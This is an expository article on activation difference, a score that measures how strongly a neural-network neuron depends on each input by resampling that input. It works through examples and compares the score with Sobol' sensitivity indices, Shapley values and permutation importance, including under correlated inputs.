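# Activation difference: scoring a neuron's inputs by resampling them one at a time

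## How activation difference is defined and computed

Activation difference is a score for how strongly one neuron in a neural network depends on one of its inputs. To compute it, one takes points from the data, replaces that input's value with a value from elsewhere in the data while holding the other inputs fixed, and measures how far the neuron's output moves on average. Dividing this average by the output's usual spread removes the neuron's arbitrary units. This form of the score comes from *Opening the black box of neural nets*, by the Harvard physicists Roxlo and Reece (2018). They had trained networks to distinguish supersymmetric particles from top quarks and wanted to know what the networks had learned.

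Here, a neuron is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a single number z(x), its activation. In the first layer of a network, this function is a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve. In deeper layers, a neuron takes the outputs of earlier neurons, so its activation is still a function of the original inputs. It is hard to tell from the weights which of those inputs matter, but we can run the network to compute the activation for any x.

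Roxlo and Reece give an example of why it helps to know which inputs a network relies on. Suppose a network that distinguishes real particle collisions from simulated ones marks some real collisions as very unlike the simulation. These could be evidence of new physics, or the simulation software could be modeling a messy process badly. A physicist who doesn't know which measurements drove the classification has to search through the marked collisions by hand, which is most of the work the network was meant to save. Learning that the classification depends on, say, three of nineteen measurements would narrow the search a great deal, though it wouldn't settle which explanation is right.

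### The formula

For a neuron z and its input number i, the definition is

AD_i(z) = (1/σ_z) Σ_x p(x) Σ_{x_i′} p(x_i′ | x_{/i}) |z(x) − z(x_{/i}, x_i′)|

It reads most easily from the inside out. x_{/i} is the data point x with its i-th entry taken out, and x_i′ is the replacement for that entry, so z(x_{/i}, x_i′) is the neuron's output on the altered point. The vertical bars keep the size of the change and drop its sign. The inner sum averages that size over the possible replacements, and the weight p(x_i′ | x_{/i}) is the probability of each replacement given the values of the other inputs. The outer sum averages over data points, with p(x) the probability of the point x. Finally, σ_z is the standard deviation of the neuron's output over the data. (Roxlo and Reece print the formula without the prime, so that x_i stands for both the old value and the new one.)

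The result has no units. A score of 0.4 means that replacing the input changes the neuron's output, on average, by 0.4 standard deviations of that output.

### Marginal and conditional resampling

The computation differs from the definition in one factor. The definition uses p(x_i′ | x_{/i}), the input's distribution among data points that agree on all the other inputs. Drawing the replacement from that distribution is *conditional resampling*. Roxlo and Reece instead draw it from p(x_i′), the input's overall distribution, regardless of the other inputs' values. This is *marginal resampling*. They acknowledge the change and justify it by treating the inputs as independent, so that p(x_i′ | x_{/i}) ≈ p(x_i′). This *independence approximation* is common. For example, *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), which presents a different importance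 score, also uses marginal sampling in its experiments and notes that this corresponds to assuming independent features.

If the inputs are independent, the two distributions are the same, so both kinds of resampling give the same result. Otherwise they give different quantities, which can differ greatly. If two inputs x₁ and x₂ are exact copies of each other, for example, x₁ has only one possible value given x₂. Conditional resampling therefore always returns the original value, and both inputs score zero, however heavily the neuron weights them. Marginal resampling will often pair a new x₁ with an x₂ that does not match it. The network then runs on an *off-distribution point*, a combination of values that the data never or almost never contain, and its output there counts in the average like any other.

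The definition is hard to compute as written. With 19 inputs, most of them continuous, hardly any two collisions will agree on the other 18 values, so one needs a model of the conditional distribution to draw replacements from. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) offer several such models in *xplainfi*, a software package for importance scores. The one that assumes normally distributed data is fast but handles only continuous inputs, while a more flexible one built on random forests takes more computation. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, uses a rougher method that draws replacements from the nearest rows of the data, measuring distance on the two features most correlated with the one under study. All of these methods introduce their own error and are more complicated than marginal resampling, which only requires shuffling a column of numbers.

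"Approximation" is arguably the wrong word for the marginal version when the inputs depend on each other. As Oh points out, conditional replacement respects the joint distribution but changes what the score measures. The marginal score describes the neuron as a function, measuring how far z moves when x_i varies over its whole range and the other inputs stay fixed. The conditional score measures how far z moves when x_i varies only as much as the other inputs allow. These are different quantities, so collecting more data will not make the scores converge.

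### The computation, step by step

With marginal resampling, the score for input i takes five steps.

1. Draw N points from the data, run the network on them and record the neuron's output for each. The standard deviation of these outputs is σ_z.
2. In a copy of the N points, shuffle the column that holds input i and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the network on the altered copy.
4. Take the absolute difference between the old and new output for each point, and average over the N points.
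5. Divide by σ_z.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for every input, so each input requires about N forward passes (runs of the network from input to output). Roxlo and Reece's networks have 19 inputs, which makes 20N passes, counting the first batch. Each pass computes all the neurons, so the same passes can score every neuron in the network. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) criticize methods of this kind because each change needs its own forward pass. This is a minor problem with 19 inputs but a serious one with images, where every pixel is an input.

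For example, let z = 2x₁ + x₂, and let the data be four equally likely points, with x₁ and x₂ each 0 or 1. The inputs are independent, so marginal and conditional resampling are equivalent, and each replacement is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| x₁ | x₂ | z | z with x₁ set to 0 or 1 | Average change | z with x₂ set to 0 or 1 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
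| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 3 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 or 3 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 0.5 |

The outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 have mean 1.5 and variance 1.25, so σ_z = √1.25 ≈ 1.118. The scores are 1/1.118 ≈ 0.894 for x₁ and 0.5/1.118 ≈ 0.447 for x₂. The first is twice the second, as expected from the weights. The scores do not add up to 1, and the definition does not require them to.

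The table averages over every replacement, but in practice the score is computed from only a sample of them. Shuffling the x₁ column of these four points once leaves it unchanged with probability 1/6, changes two of the four entries with probability 2/3, and changes all four with probability 1/6. The corresponding scores are 0, 0.894 and 1.789. Their average over shuffles is correct, but the score from a single shuffle of four points can be far off. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For the same neuron and 10,000 independently drawn points, the standard error is roughly 0.009.

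Repeating the shuffle and averaging makes the result more stable, as Burk and colleagues advise for scores that depend on random shuffles, but it can't remove the error that comes from having only N points. For a related score, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) avoids the randomness by pairing each point with the value from every other point. This takes N(N − 1) passes, so the paper also gives a version that needs fewer, which splits the sample into halves and swaps the column between them. Both methods are unbiased, and both also work for the average change in a neuron's output. A random shuffle sometimes leaves a point with its own value, which multiplies the expected average change by 1 − 1/N. This effect is negligible unless N is small.

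### Why the formula has this shape

The score uses absolute values because signed changes would cancel. In the example, half of the resamples that change x₁ move it from 0 to 1 and raise z by 2, and the other half move it from 1 to 0 and lower z by 2, so the average change is zero. Under conditional resampling, the signed score would be zero for every input of every neuron, because the altered points have the same distribution as the original ones and therefore the same average z. Taking absolute values removes the direction of the effect. In the neuron −2x₁ + x₂, x₁ has the same score of 0.894, so the score doesn't show whether an input pushes the neuron up or down.

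Because the score is an average over the data, it describes the neuron in general rather than its behaviour on one collision. The average also hides how an input's effect varies between collisions. An input that moves the neuron by five standard deviations on one point in a hundred, and not at all on the others, scores 0.05, the same as an input that moves it by a twentieth of a standard deviation every time. Oh analyses single predictions for this sort of reason. In a model of medical-insurance costs, Oh found that smoking has a large effect by itself, plus a further effect that depends on the person's other features and changes sign at a body-mass index of 30. Averaging the absolute changes over all customers would show that smoking matters a lot, but not that part of its effect varies between people and changes sign.

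Dividing by σ_z makes the score independent of the neuron's units, which are arbitrary. Multiplying a neuron's output by ten makes every change ten times larger, but it does the same to σ_z, so the score stays the same. Roxlo and Reece say they divide because activation ranges differ between neurons, but add that they never compare scores between neurons. The division is therefore unnecessary for their purpose, since σ_z is the same for all inputs of one neuron and cannot alter their ranking. It does make the numbers easier to read, but it also leaves the score undefined for a neuron whose output never varies over the data.

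### Gradients and permutation importance

The obvious alternative is the gradient, the slope ∂z/∂x_i of the neuron's output with respect to each input at a given point. It takes less compute, since one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all inputs. In the example, the slopes are 2 and 1, in the same ratio as the activation differences, but only because x₁ and x₂ have the same spread. If x₁ took the values 0 and 0.1 instead, its slope would still be 2, but resampling it would move z by 0.1 on average, against 0.5 for x₂, so x₂ would have the higher activation difference. The rankings would differ because a slope gives the response to a very small step, whereas activation difference uses steps of the size that occur in the data.

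Slopes are also zero where a neuron's output has levelled off. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with an output that rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, both slopes are zero. Single replacements also miss the inputs' effect at that point, because setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged. Averaging over data helps. If the inputs are independently 0 or 1, replacing one can change the output when the other is 0, so both get a positive score.

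A more similar method is *permutation importance*, which measures how much a model's prediction error rises when one input column is shuffled. The steps listed in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* are nearly the same: score the model, shuffle a column, score it again, repeat, and average the loss of performance. But performance means agreement with correct answers, so permutation importance needs labels. Activation difference compares a neuron's output with its output before resampling, so it can be used on a neuron in the middle of a network, which has no correct answer.

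Permutation importance and activation difference can rank inputs in opposite orders. Suppose someone uses z = 2x₁ + x₂ to predict y, which actually equals x₂. The mean squared error is 2, all of it due to x₁. Shuffling x₁ leaves the error at 2 on average, because x₁ is unrelated to y, while shuffling x₂ raises it to 2.5. Permutation importance is therefore 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, whereas activation difference is twice as large for x₁ as for x₂. Both are correct, because x₁ has the larger influence on the output but that influence doesn't help predict y. Fisher and colleagues mention a 2016 paper by Datta and coworkers that, like Roxlo and Reece's, measures the change in predictions without using the labels.

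### Where the name comes from, and what else it means

Roxlo and Reece cite three precursors. In a 2008 paper, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko scored a feature by how much a single prediction changes when the feature is unknown. The other two papers applied this idea to image classifiers. The later one, *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017), already uses the term "activation difference" and the symbol AD_i, but for a signed quantity on a single input. It averages over replacements before subtracting and does not divide by σ_z.

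Other work uses the name for subtractions that don't involve resampling. Shrikumar and colleagues subtract a neuron's activation on a chosen reference input from its activation on the actual input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts a language model's activations before further training from its activations afterward. Work on steering language models, such as *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) and the methods in the survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026), subtracts the activations one prompt produces from those a contrasting prompt produces in the same model.

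## Neurons with independent inputs, worked by hand

When a simple neuron's inputs are independent, we can score them by hand. The results show roughly what counts as a high or low activation difference. They also connect the measure to an older one from statistics and show how it scores inputs that matter only in combination.

### A linear neuron

Take a neuron that computes a weighted sum, z = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b, and let the inputs be independent and Gaussian (normally distributed), with s_i the standard deviation of x_i. Replacing x_i with x_i′ changes the output by w_i(x_i′ − x_i), because the rest of the sum stays the same. The old and new values are independent draws from one distribution with variance s_i², so their difference is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2s_i². A Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ has an average absolute value of τ√(2/π). Here τ = √2 |w_i|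 s_i, which makes the average change (2/√π)|w_i|s_i. Dividing by the output's standard deviation gives

AD_i = (2/√π) |w_i| s_i / σ_z, where σ_z = √(w₁²s₁² + … + w_d²s_d²).

The constant 2/√π is about 1.128. For z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ with unit variances, σ_z is 5, so the score is 1.128 × 3/5 ≈ 0.677 for x₁ and 1.128 × 4/5 ≈ 0.903 for x₂.

A linear neuron that uses only one Gaussian input gives that input a score of 1.128. If d inputs contribute equally, each scores 1.128/√d, which is 0.798 for two inputs and 0.259 for nineteen. So 0.26 is an ordinary score in a network with nineteen inputs, even though it would be low for a neuron with two. For a linear neuron with independent Gaussian inputs, the squares of the scores add up to 4/π ≈ 1.273, though the scores themselves have no fixed sum.

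Roxlo and Reece rescale every network input by its mean and standard deviation, so each s_i is 1. If their inputs were also independent and Gaussian, ranking the inputs of a plain weighted sum by activation difference would give the same order as ranking them by the size of their weights. Resampling is more useful for neurons in deeper layers, where no single weight describes an input's effect.

The constant is different for other input distributions. It is 2/√3 ≈ 1.155 for a uniform input and exactly 1 for an input that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, as in the four-point example above. For an input that is 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, it is only 0.199. Such an input can contribute as much to the variance of z as a Gaussian input but have a score less than a fifth as high, because most resamples replace a 0 with another 0.

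### The total-effect index

Statisticians had been resampling inputs one at a time long before anyone applied the idea to neurons. They wanted to know how much of the uncertainty in a model's output came from each uncertain input. The standard answer goes back to Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, who proved that one can split a function into terms that depend on one input, on two, and so on:

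f(x) = f₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …

Each term after f₀ averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. When the inputs are independent, this makes the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. The *first-order index* S_i is the share of the variance that comes from f_i alone. The *total-effect index* S_Ti also includes every interaction term that contains x_i. Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues (2017) write in *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* that an analysis is usually considered informative if it reports at least these two indices.

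The total-effect index S_Ti can also be read as the average variance that remains in the output when we know every input except x_i, divided by the output's total variance. This reading leads to activation difference. Jansen (1999), in *Analysis of variance designs for model output*, calls the average remaining variance, before division by the total, the "all-effects variance" and estimates it by resampling.

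To see why this works, fix the other inputs and draw x_i twice. The two outputs are independent draws from one distribution, and the expected squared difference between two such draws is twice its variance. Averaging over the settings of the other inputs gives twice the all-effects variance, so

S_Ti = (average squared change in z) / (2σ_z²).

Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, proves the same identity for groups of inputs and traces it to formulas that Jansen and coworkers used in 1994 and Šaltenis and Dzemyda used in 1982. He also shows that estimates from this identity vary no more from sample to sample than those from his earlier method, which multiplies pairs of outputs. The identity is still used, for example to compute the total-effect indices in *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally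 persistent pathogens* (2026).

Activation difference averages the absolute change where Jansen's estimator averages the squared change. The average of a set of absolute values can't exceed the square root of their average square, so

AD_i ≤ √(2S_Ti) ≤ √2.

For z = 3x₁ + 4x₂, the total-effect indices are 9/25 = 0.36 for x₁ and 16/25 = 0.64 for x₂. The limits on their scores are therefore 0.849 and 1.131, and the actual scores are 0.677 and 0.903.

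No neuron with independent inputs can score as high as √2, because every resample would have to change the output by the same amount, and some resamples land on or near the old value. A tighter limit holds because the average absolute difference between two independent draws from a distribution is at most 2/√3 times its standard deviation, with equality when the distribution is uniform. Applying this at each setting of the other inputs gives AD_i ≤ (2/√3)√S_Ti, so the highest possible score is about 1.155. When inputs are correlated, scores can exceed both limits and the closed form for linear neurons can fail, so a score well above 1.155 on a large sample suggests that the inputs are dependent.

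Both measures use the same forward passes, so someone who has already resampled an input for its activation difference can also get its total-effect index by squaring the changes instead of taking absolute values, then dividing by 2σ_z². This is worth doing because squaring gives large changes more weight. In the previous section, an input with rare, large effects and an input with constant, small effects both scored 0.05, but their total-effect indices are 0.125 and 0.00125, which differ by a factor of a hundred.

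The two measures also differ on less extreme functions. Sobol′'s numerical example multiplies eight factors, each depending on one input. Two of the factors vary uniformly between 0 and 2, and the other six between 0.75 and 1.25. The variance of the product is about 1.012. Resampling one of the two strong inputs changes the product by 2/3 on average, and dividing by the standard deviation gives an activation difference of 0.663. A weak input scores 0.166, so the ratio is 4 to 1, the same as for the ranges. The total-effect indices are 0.497 and 0.041, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Both measures put the inputs in the same order, but the weak ones look far less negligible by activation difference.

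### A neuron that multiplies its inputs

Let z = x₁x₂, where each input is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability. For either value of x₁, z is equally likely to be −1 or +1, because x₂ is. The correlation between x₁ and z is therefore zero, and so is the first-order index. Mutual information, which Roxlo and Reece use to compare neurons with variables that physicists have designed, would also be zero between z and either input.

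Resampling does pick up the dependence. The new value of x₁ differs from the old one half the time, and when it does, z moves by 2. The average change is therefore 1. Since σ_z is 1, the activation difference of x₁ is also 1, and by symmetry so is that of x₂. The average squared change is 2, so both total-effect indices are 1. Sobol′ gives a chemical example of the same pattern. The amounts of two elements may each have a small index while the pair has a large one, which suggests that compounds containing both elements are important.

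In the product x₁x₂, each input gets credit for the whole interaction and scores 1. If the neuron were the sum x₁ + x₂, each would score only 0.707. x₁ also scores 1 if the neuron computes x₁ alone, so its score shows that it matters but not whether it acts by itself. The score of x₂ distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 for x₁x₂ and 0 for x₁. So does the first-order index of x₁, which is 0 for x₁x₂ and 1 for x₁.

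### A Boolean rule and its silent rows

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, whose 2008 method Roxlo and Reece cite as a precursor, worked through a rule with four binary attributes. The class C is 1 when A₁ is 1 and A₂ equals A₃, and 0 otherwise. A₄ has no effect on C.

Their method explains one prediction at a time. It takes the *prediction difference*, f(x) − f(x_{/i}), where f(x) is the model's probability for a class and f(x_{/i}) is its probability when attribute i is unknown. Most models can't run with a missing input, so they average over the values it could have had:

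f(x_{/i}) = Σ_a p(a | x_{/i}) f(x_{/i}, a) ≈ Σ_a p(a) f(x_{/i}, a).

The second step is the independence approximation that Roxlo and Reece made ten years later.

For the Boolean rule, the approximation is exact if all sixteen combinations of attribute values are equally likely. These combinations fall into four cases of four each. The table gives the prediction differences for a model that has learned the rule perfectly, where f is the probability that C is 1.

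| A₁ | A₂ and A₃ | C | A₁ unknown | A₂ unknown | A₃ unknown | A₄ unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | different | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | equal | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last case, every attribute scores zero. Setting A₁ to 1 doesn't change the prediction while A₂ and A₃ differ, and making A₂ and A₃ equal doesn't change it while A₁ is 0. Two attributes have to change before the prediction does, and the method changes only one at a time. For a quarter of the data, the scores therefore imply that no attribute affected the prediction.

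Activation difference includes those rows in its average. Because C is always 0 or 1, all the changes from a given row have the same sign, so the average absolute change for that row is the absolute value of the prediction difference. The average over the sixteen rows is 0.25 for each of A₁, A₂ and A₃. C equals 1 a quarter of the time, so its standard deviation is √(3/16) ≈ 0.433. Dividing by this gives scores of 0.577 for each of these three attributes and 0 for the fourth. The scores correctly identify the three relevant attributes, but they don't show that on four of the rows no single replacement changes C.

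These zeros are a worse problem for explaining one prediction than for describing a neuron, because an input that scores zero at one point can still score well over the whole data set if resampling it changes the output at other points. When inputs are independent, an input scores zero over the whole data set only if the output doesn't depend on it, except at combinations of values with zero probability. Sobol′ points out that the same is true of the total-effect index.

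The following table compares the three measures on the neurons worked so far.

| Function | Input | First-order index | Total-effect index | Activation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + 4x₂, Gaussian inputs | x₁ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.677 |
| | x₂ | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.903 |
| Sobol′'s product of eight factors | each strong input | 0.329 | 0.497 | 0.663 |
| | each weak input | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.166 |
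| x₁x₂, inputs −1 or +1 | each | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A₁ ∧ (A₂ ≡ A₃) | A₁ | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| | A₂ and A₃, each | 0 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| | A₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Activation difference gives A₁, A₂ and A₃ the same score in the Boolean rule, even though A₁ has some effect by itself and the other two matter only through each other. The table also shows that an input can have a higher total-effect index than an input in another neuron but a lower activation difference. A₁ has a slightly higher index than x₂ in the linear neuron, 0.667 against 0.64, but a much lower activation difference, because three quarters of the resamples of A₁ leave C unchanged.

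Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko also tested their method on artificial data sets, where the concept behind the class labels is known, and reported that the explanations closely followed the models they had trained. An explanation that follows a model closely may not recover the concept, because the model may not have learned it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) give examples in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, using a later method on similar data. In one data set, the class depends on whether an odd number of three binary features equal 1. Logistic regression can't learn this rule, so the explanation of its prediction gives the features no significant influence. In another, all the features are irrelevant, but a support vector machine overfits the noise, and the explanation shows the patterns the model found. Activation difference has the same limitation,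 since it never uses the correct answers.

### Averaging over subsets of inputs

Štrumbelj and Kononenko object to replacing one input at a time, using an example simpler than the Boolean rule. Someone who knows logic evaluates "1 OR 1" as 1, and still gets 1 if we hide either value alone. A one-at-a-time method therefore wrongly scores both values as irrelevant.

They remedy this by hiding every possible subset of the inputs. For a subset S, they define Δ(S) as the model's average prediction when only the inputs in S are known, minus its average prediction when none are. An input's contribution is how much learning its value changes the prediction, averaged over all orders of learning the inputs. This is the *Shapley value* from game theory, a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, members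 with identical effects get equal shares, a member with no effect gets nothing, and a member's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in each.

In "1 OR 1", the average prediction with both values hidden is 3/4, and learning either value raises it to 1. Whichever value comes first gets the whole increase of 1/4 and the other gets nothing, so each contributes 1/8 on average.

The same calculation gives an answer for the silent rows of the Boolean rule. Before any input is known, the probability that C is 1 is 1/4. In these rows the prediction is 0, so the Shapley values divide a drop of 1/4 among the inputs. Learning that A₁ is 0 is enough to show that C is 0. Learning that A₂ and A₃ differ is also enough, but that takes both values. The Shapley values are −1/6 for A₁, −1/24 each for A₂ and A₃, and 0 for A₄, which add up to −1/4. Unlike the single replacements, they reflect that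 A₁ alone could have determined the result.

The amount of computation is much higher. The number of subsets doubles with every added input, and nineteen inputs already have 524,288. Instead of listing them all, Štrumbelj and Kononenko take samples. For each sample, they pick a random order of the inputs and a random point, run the model with and without the input's actual value, and record the difference. In the worst case, keeping 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value takes about 65,000 samples per feature, with two runs of the model per sample. In practice, the differences vary less than that. Their hepatitis data set has nineteen features, and based on the largest average variance they report for it, we estimate that explaining a single prediction to that accuracy takes up to about 62,000 samples across all features, or 124,000 runs. Activation difference with 10,000 data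 points would take 200,000 runs on a network with nineteen inputs, but those runs score every neuron over the whole data set.

Most of the explanations took less than a minute on a laptop. They took longer for a boosted naive Bayes model on a few data sets and for a neural network on a mushroom data set. The method became impractical on a heart-rhythm data set with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of the boosted model took more than an hour.

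Averaging over subsets also doesn't account for dependence between inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko fill in the hidden features as if all combinations of values were equally likely, which is a stronger assumption than independence. This assumption holds for the Boolean rule but seldom for real measurements.

### Inputs that the experimenter sets

In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) create independent inputs for three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. They alter whole images with *augmentations*, such as erasing a rectangle, blurring, rotating, or changing the hue, and treat each neuron as a function of the augmentation settings. They do this instead of resampling pixels, which depend strongly on their neighbours. One set of experiments combines five augmentations and another seven. Both also vary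 the class of the image, whether it comes from the training or the validation data, and the order of the augmentations.

In the version they use for Sobol' indices, they draw each of these factors separately from its own distribution, so the factors are independent and the total-effect index has its usual meaning. On AlexNet, the computation took about 2.4 million samples for the smaller set of augmentations and 2.9 million for the larger.

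In the results, the order of the augmentations follows the same pattern as the inputs to the product neuron. It has a low first-order index but a high total-effect index, which means that it affects neurons mainly through its interactions with other factors. The first-order index of the image's class rises in deeper layers, as expected in a network whose final output is the class, though some deep neurons still respond strongly to simple changes such as conversion to grayscale. As with permutation importance, the sensitivity of neurons to a factor can differ from that factor's effect on accuracy. Mirroring the images lowers AlexNet's accuracy only from 56.3% to 56.2%, but produces clear patterns of sensitivity inside the networks.

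Kharyuk and colleagues checked their indices by rescaling activations according to each neuron's sensitivity to one augmentation, then testing whether this disrupted predictions most on images altered in the same way. First-order indices and Shapley values often passed this test, for instance with grayscale and hue. Total-effect indices mostly failed it, probably because they include interactions with other factors, according to the paper. Activation difference also gives each input full credit for its interactions, so it may be just as poor at singling out the factor a neuron specializes in.

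Independence by design has a drawback that concerns Kharyuk and colleagues: applying five or seven augmentations to the same image can make it unlike anything in the original data. For their Shapley values, they add a random switch that turns each augmentation on or off. When the switch is off, the augmentation's settings are fixed at values that leave the image unchanged, so the settings now depend on the switch. They conclude that independence is lost and that Sobol' indices would be unreliable here.

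That conclusion seems too strong if one treats each augmentation as a unit. An augmentation's switch and settings depend on each other, but they are independent of those of the other augmentations. Jansen's formula also applies to independent groups of inputs, so one could use *group resampling*, which replaces an augmentation's switch and settings together, taking both from the same other sample. This would still give a valid total-effect index for each augmentation, and the limits on activation difference would still hold.

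## A linear neuron with two correlated inputs

A linear neuron with two correlated inputs is enough to show how much marginal and conditional scores can differ. Let z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both inputs are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ.

The correlation changes the spread of the neuron's output. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, so

σ_z² = w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂.

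Correlation makes z vary more than it would with independent inputs if the two weighted inputs usually push z the same way, and less if they usually push it in opposite directions and partly cancel.

Marginal resampling ignores the correlation, so the average change is still (2/√π)|w_i|, as for independent inputs. The marginal score is

AD_i = 1.128|w_i| / σ_z.

Conditional resampling has less room to move. Given x₂, the input x₁ is Gaussian with mean ρx₂ and variance 1 − ρ². The old value and its replacement are two independent draws from this narrower distribution, so their difference has variance 2(1 − ρ²). The conditional score is therefore the marginal one times √(1 − ρ²):

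AD_i = 1.128|w_i|√(1 − ρ²) / σ_z.

At ρ = 0.9 the extra factor is 0.436. The table gives the scores for two pairs of weights. Within each row, x₁ and x₂ have the same score.

| Weights | ρ | σ_z | Marginal score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1.414 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1.414 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 1.949 | 0.579 | 0.252 |
| (1, −1) | 0.9 | 0.447 | 2.523 | 1.100 |

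Marginal resampling moves the output by the same average amount, 1.128, in all four rows, so the scores differ only because σ_z does. The neuron in the last row computes the difference between two nearly equal measurements, which is usually small. Shuffling one of them produces differences that almost never occur in the data. The neuron therefore scores 2.523 even though it responds no more strongly to x₁ than the others do.

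With two inputs, the factor √(1 − ρ²) is the same for both, so the two versions rank them alike. The rankings can differ when there is a third input, x₃, that is independent of the other two. The marginal and conditional scores of x₃ are equal, while at ρ = 0.9 the conditional score of x₁ is less than half its marginal score. Under conditional resampling, x₁ then ties with x₃ only if its weight is 2.29 times as large. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024) reports the same kind of effect in simulations with a related conditional score, which ranked two correlated inputs correctly when their correlation was below 0.5 but too low when it was 0.5 or higher, even when the fitted model had the right form.

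Formulas similar to both of these appear in work on linear regression. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) shows that in an additive model, permutation importance is twice the variance of the input's own term, which here is 2w_i². Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, take the square root of this and compare it with a refitting score, which scrambles an input in the training data, trains the model again and measures how much worse it predicts. Correlation affects the permutation score only if it changes the input's variance, but the refitting score shrinks to zero as the inputs become copies of each other. With two inputs of unit variance, their refitting formula simplifies to |w_i|√(1 − ρ²), which depends on weight and correlation in the same way as the conditional score.

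### Scores above √2

With independent inputs, no activation difference can exceed √2 ≈ 1.414, and the tighter limit is 1.155. Conditional resampling obeys both limits for any inputs, because at each setting of the other inputs, the old and new values are independent draws from one distribution, which is all the derivation in the previous section requires. The limits may not hold for marginal resampling when inputs depend on each other, because it averages changes computed without the correlation, then divides by a σ_z that includes it.

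A marginal score above √2 therefore shows that the inputs are dependent, provided the sample is large enough to rule out chance. If the score is below √2, the inputs could be either dependent or independent. In the table, the weights (1, 1) give 0.579 on the same data for which (1, −1) gives 2.523.

If ρw₁w₂ is positive or zero, the check misses any correlation between the inputs, because σ_z is at least as large as either weight and no score exceeds 1.128. The score can be higher only when the inputs' contributions oppose each other. For a given ρ, the marginal score of x₁ is largest when w₂ = −ρw₁, where the neuron computes the part of x₁ that can't be predicted from x₂. The score is then 1.128/√(1 − ρ²), which exceeds √2 only if the correlation is stronger than about 0.60. A correlation of 0.22 can be enough to exceed the lower limit of 1.155. The check is mainly useful for reading published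 scores, since anyone who has the data would do better to look at the inputs' correlations directly.

### Two copies of one input

As ρ approaches 1, the inputs become copies of a single measurement x. The neurons x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 10x₁ − 8x₂ then all equal 2x on every data point, so no amount of data from this source can distinguish them. Their scores are:

| Neuron | Marginal, x₁ | Marginal, x₂ | Conditional, each input | Both inputs resampled together |
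|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0 | 1.128 |
| 2x₁ | 1.128 | 0 | 0 | 1.128 |
| 10x₁ − 8x₂ | 5.642 | 4.514 | 0 | 1.128 |

The marginal scores for x₁ differ by a factor of ten, which is in one sense correct, because the three neurons compute different functions. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the first neuron outputs 0, the second 2 and the third 18, which is nine standard deviations of z. Whether this matters depends on the inputs the network will receive in use. If x₁ and x₂ come from two sensors and one of them breaks, the third neuron fails badly. If they are the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, rescaled, such a point never occurs and the difference doesn't matter.

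The data don't determine which of the three neurons is learned, so the result depends on the training procedure. Roxlo and Reece added a small L1 penalty, which is based on the sum of a network's absolute weights. That sum is 2, 2 and 18 for these neurons, so the penalty strongly disfavours the third but doesn't distinguish between the first two. The sums of squared weights are 2, 4 and 164, so a penalty on those would favour the first. A marginal score can therefore reflect the choice of penalty as much as the data. Outputs at off-distribution points are even less predictable in flexible models, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) reports misleading importances for random forests and neural networks where linear models gave accurate ones.

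Conditional resampling removes the disagreement because it gives two inputs that are exact copies of each other a score of zero in any neuron. Neurons that behave identically on the data then get the same scores for these inputs, but the zeros don't help show what a neuron computes.

### Resampling the copies together

Group resampling replaces x₁ and x₂ together with their values from one other data point, so each new pair is one that occurs in the data. All three neurons change by 2(x′ − x), where x′ is the new value of the shared measurement, so each group score is 1.128.

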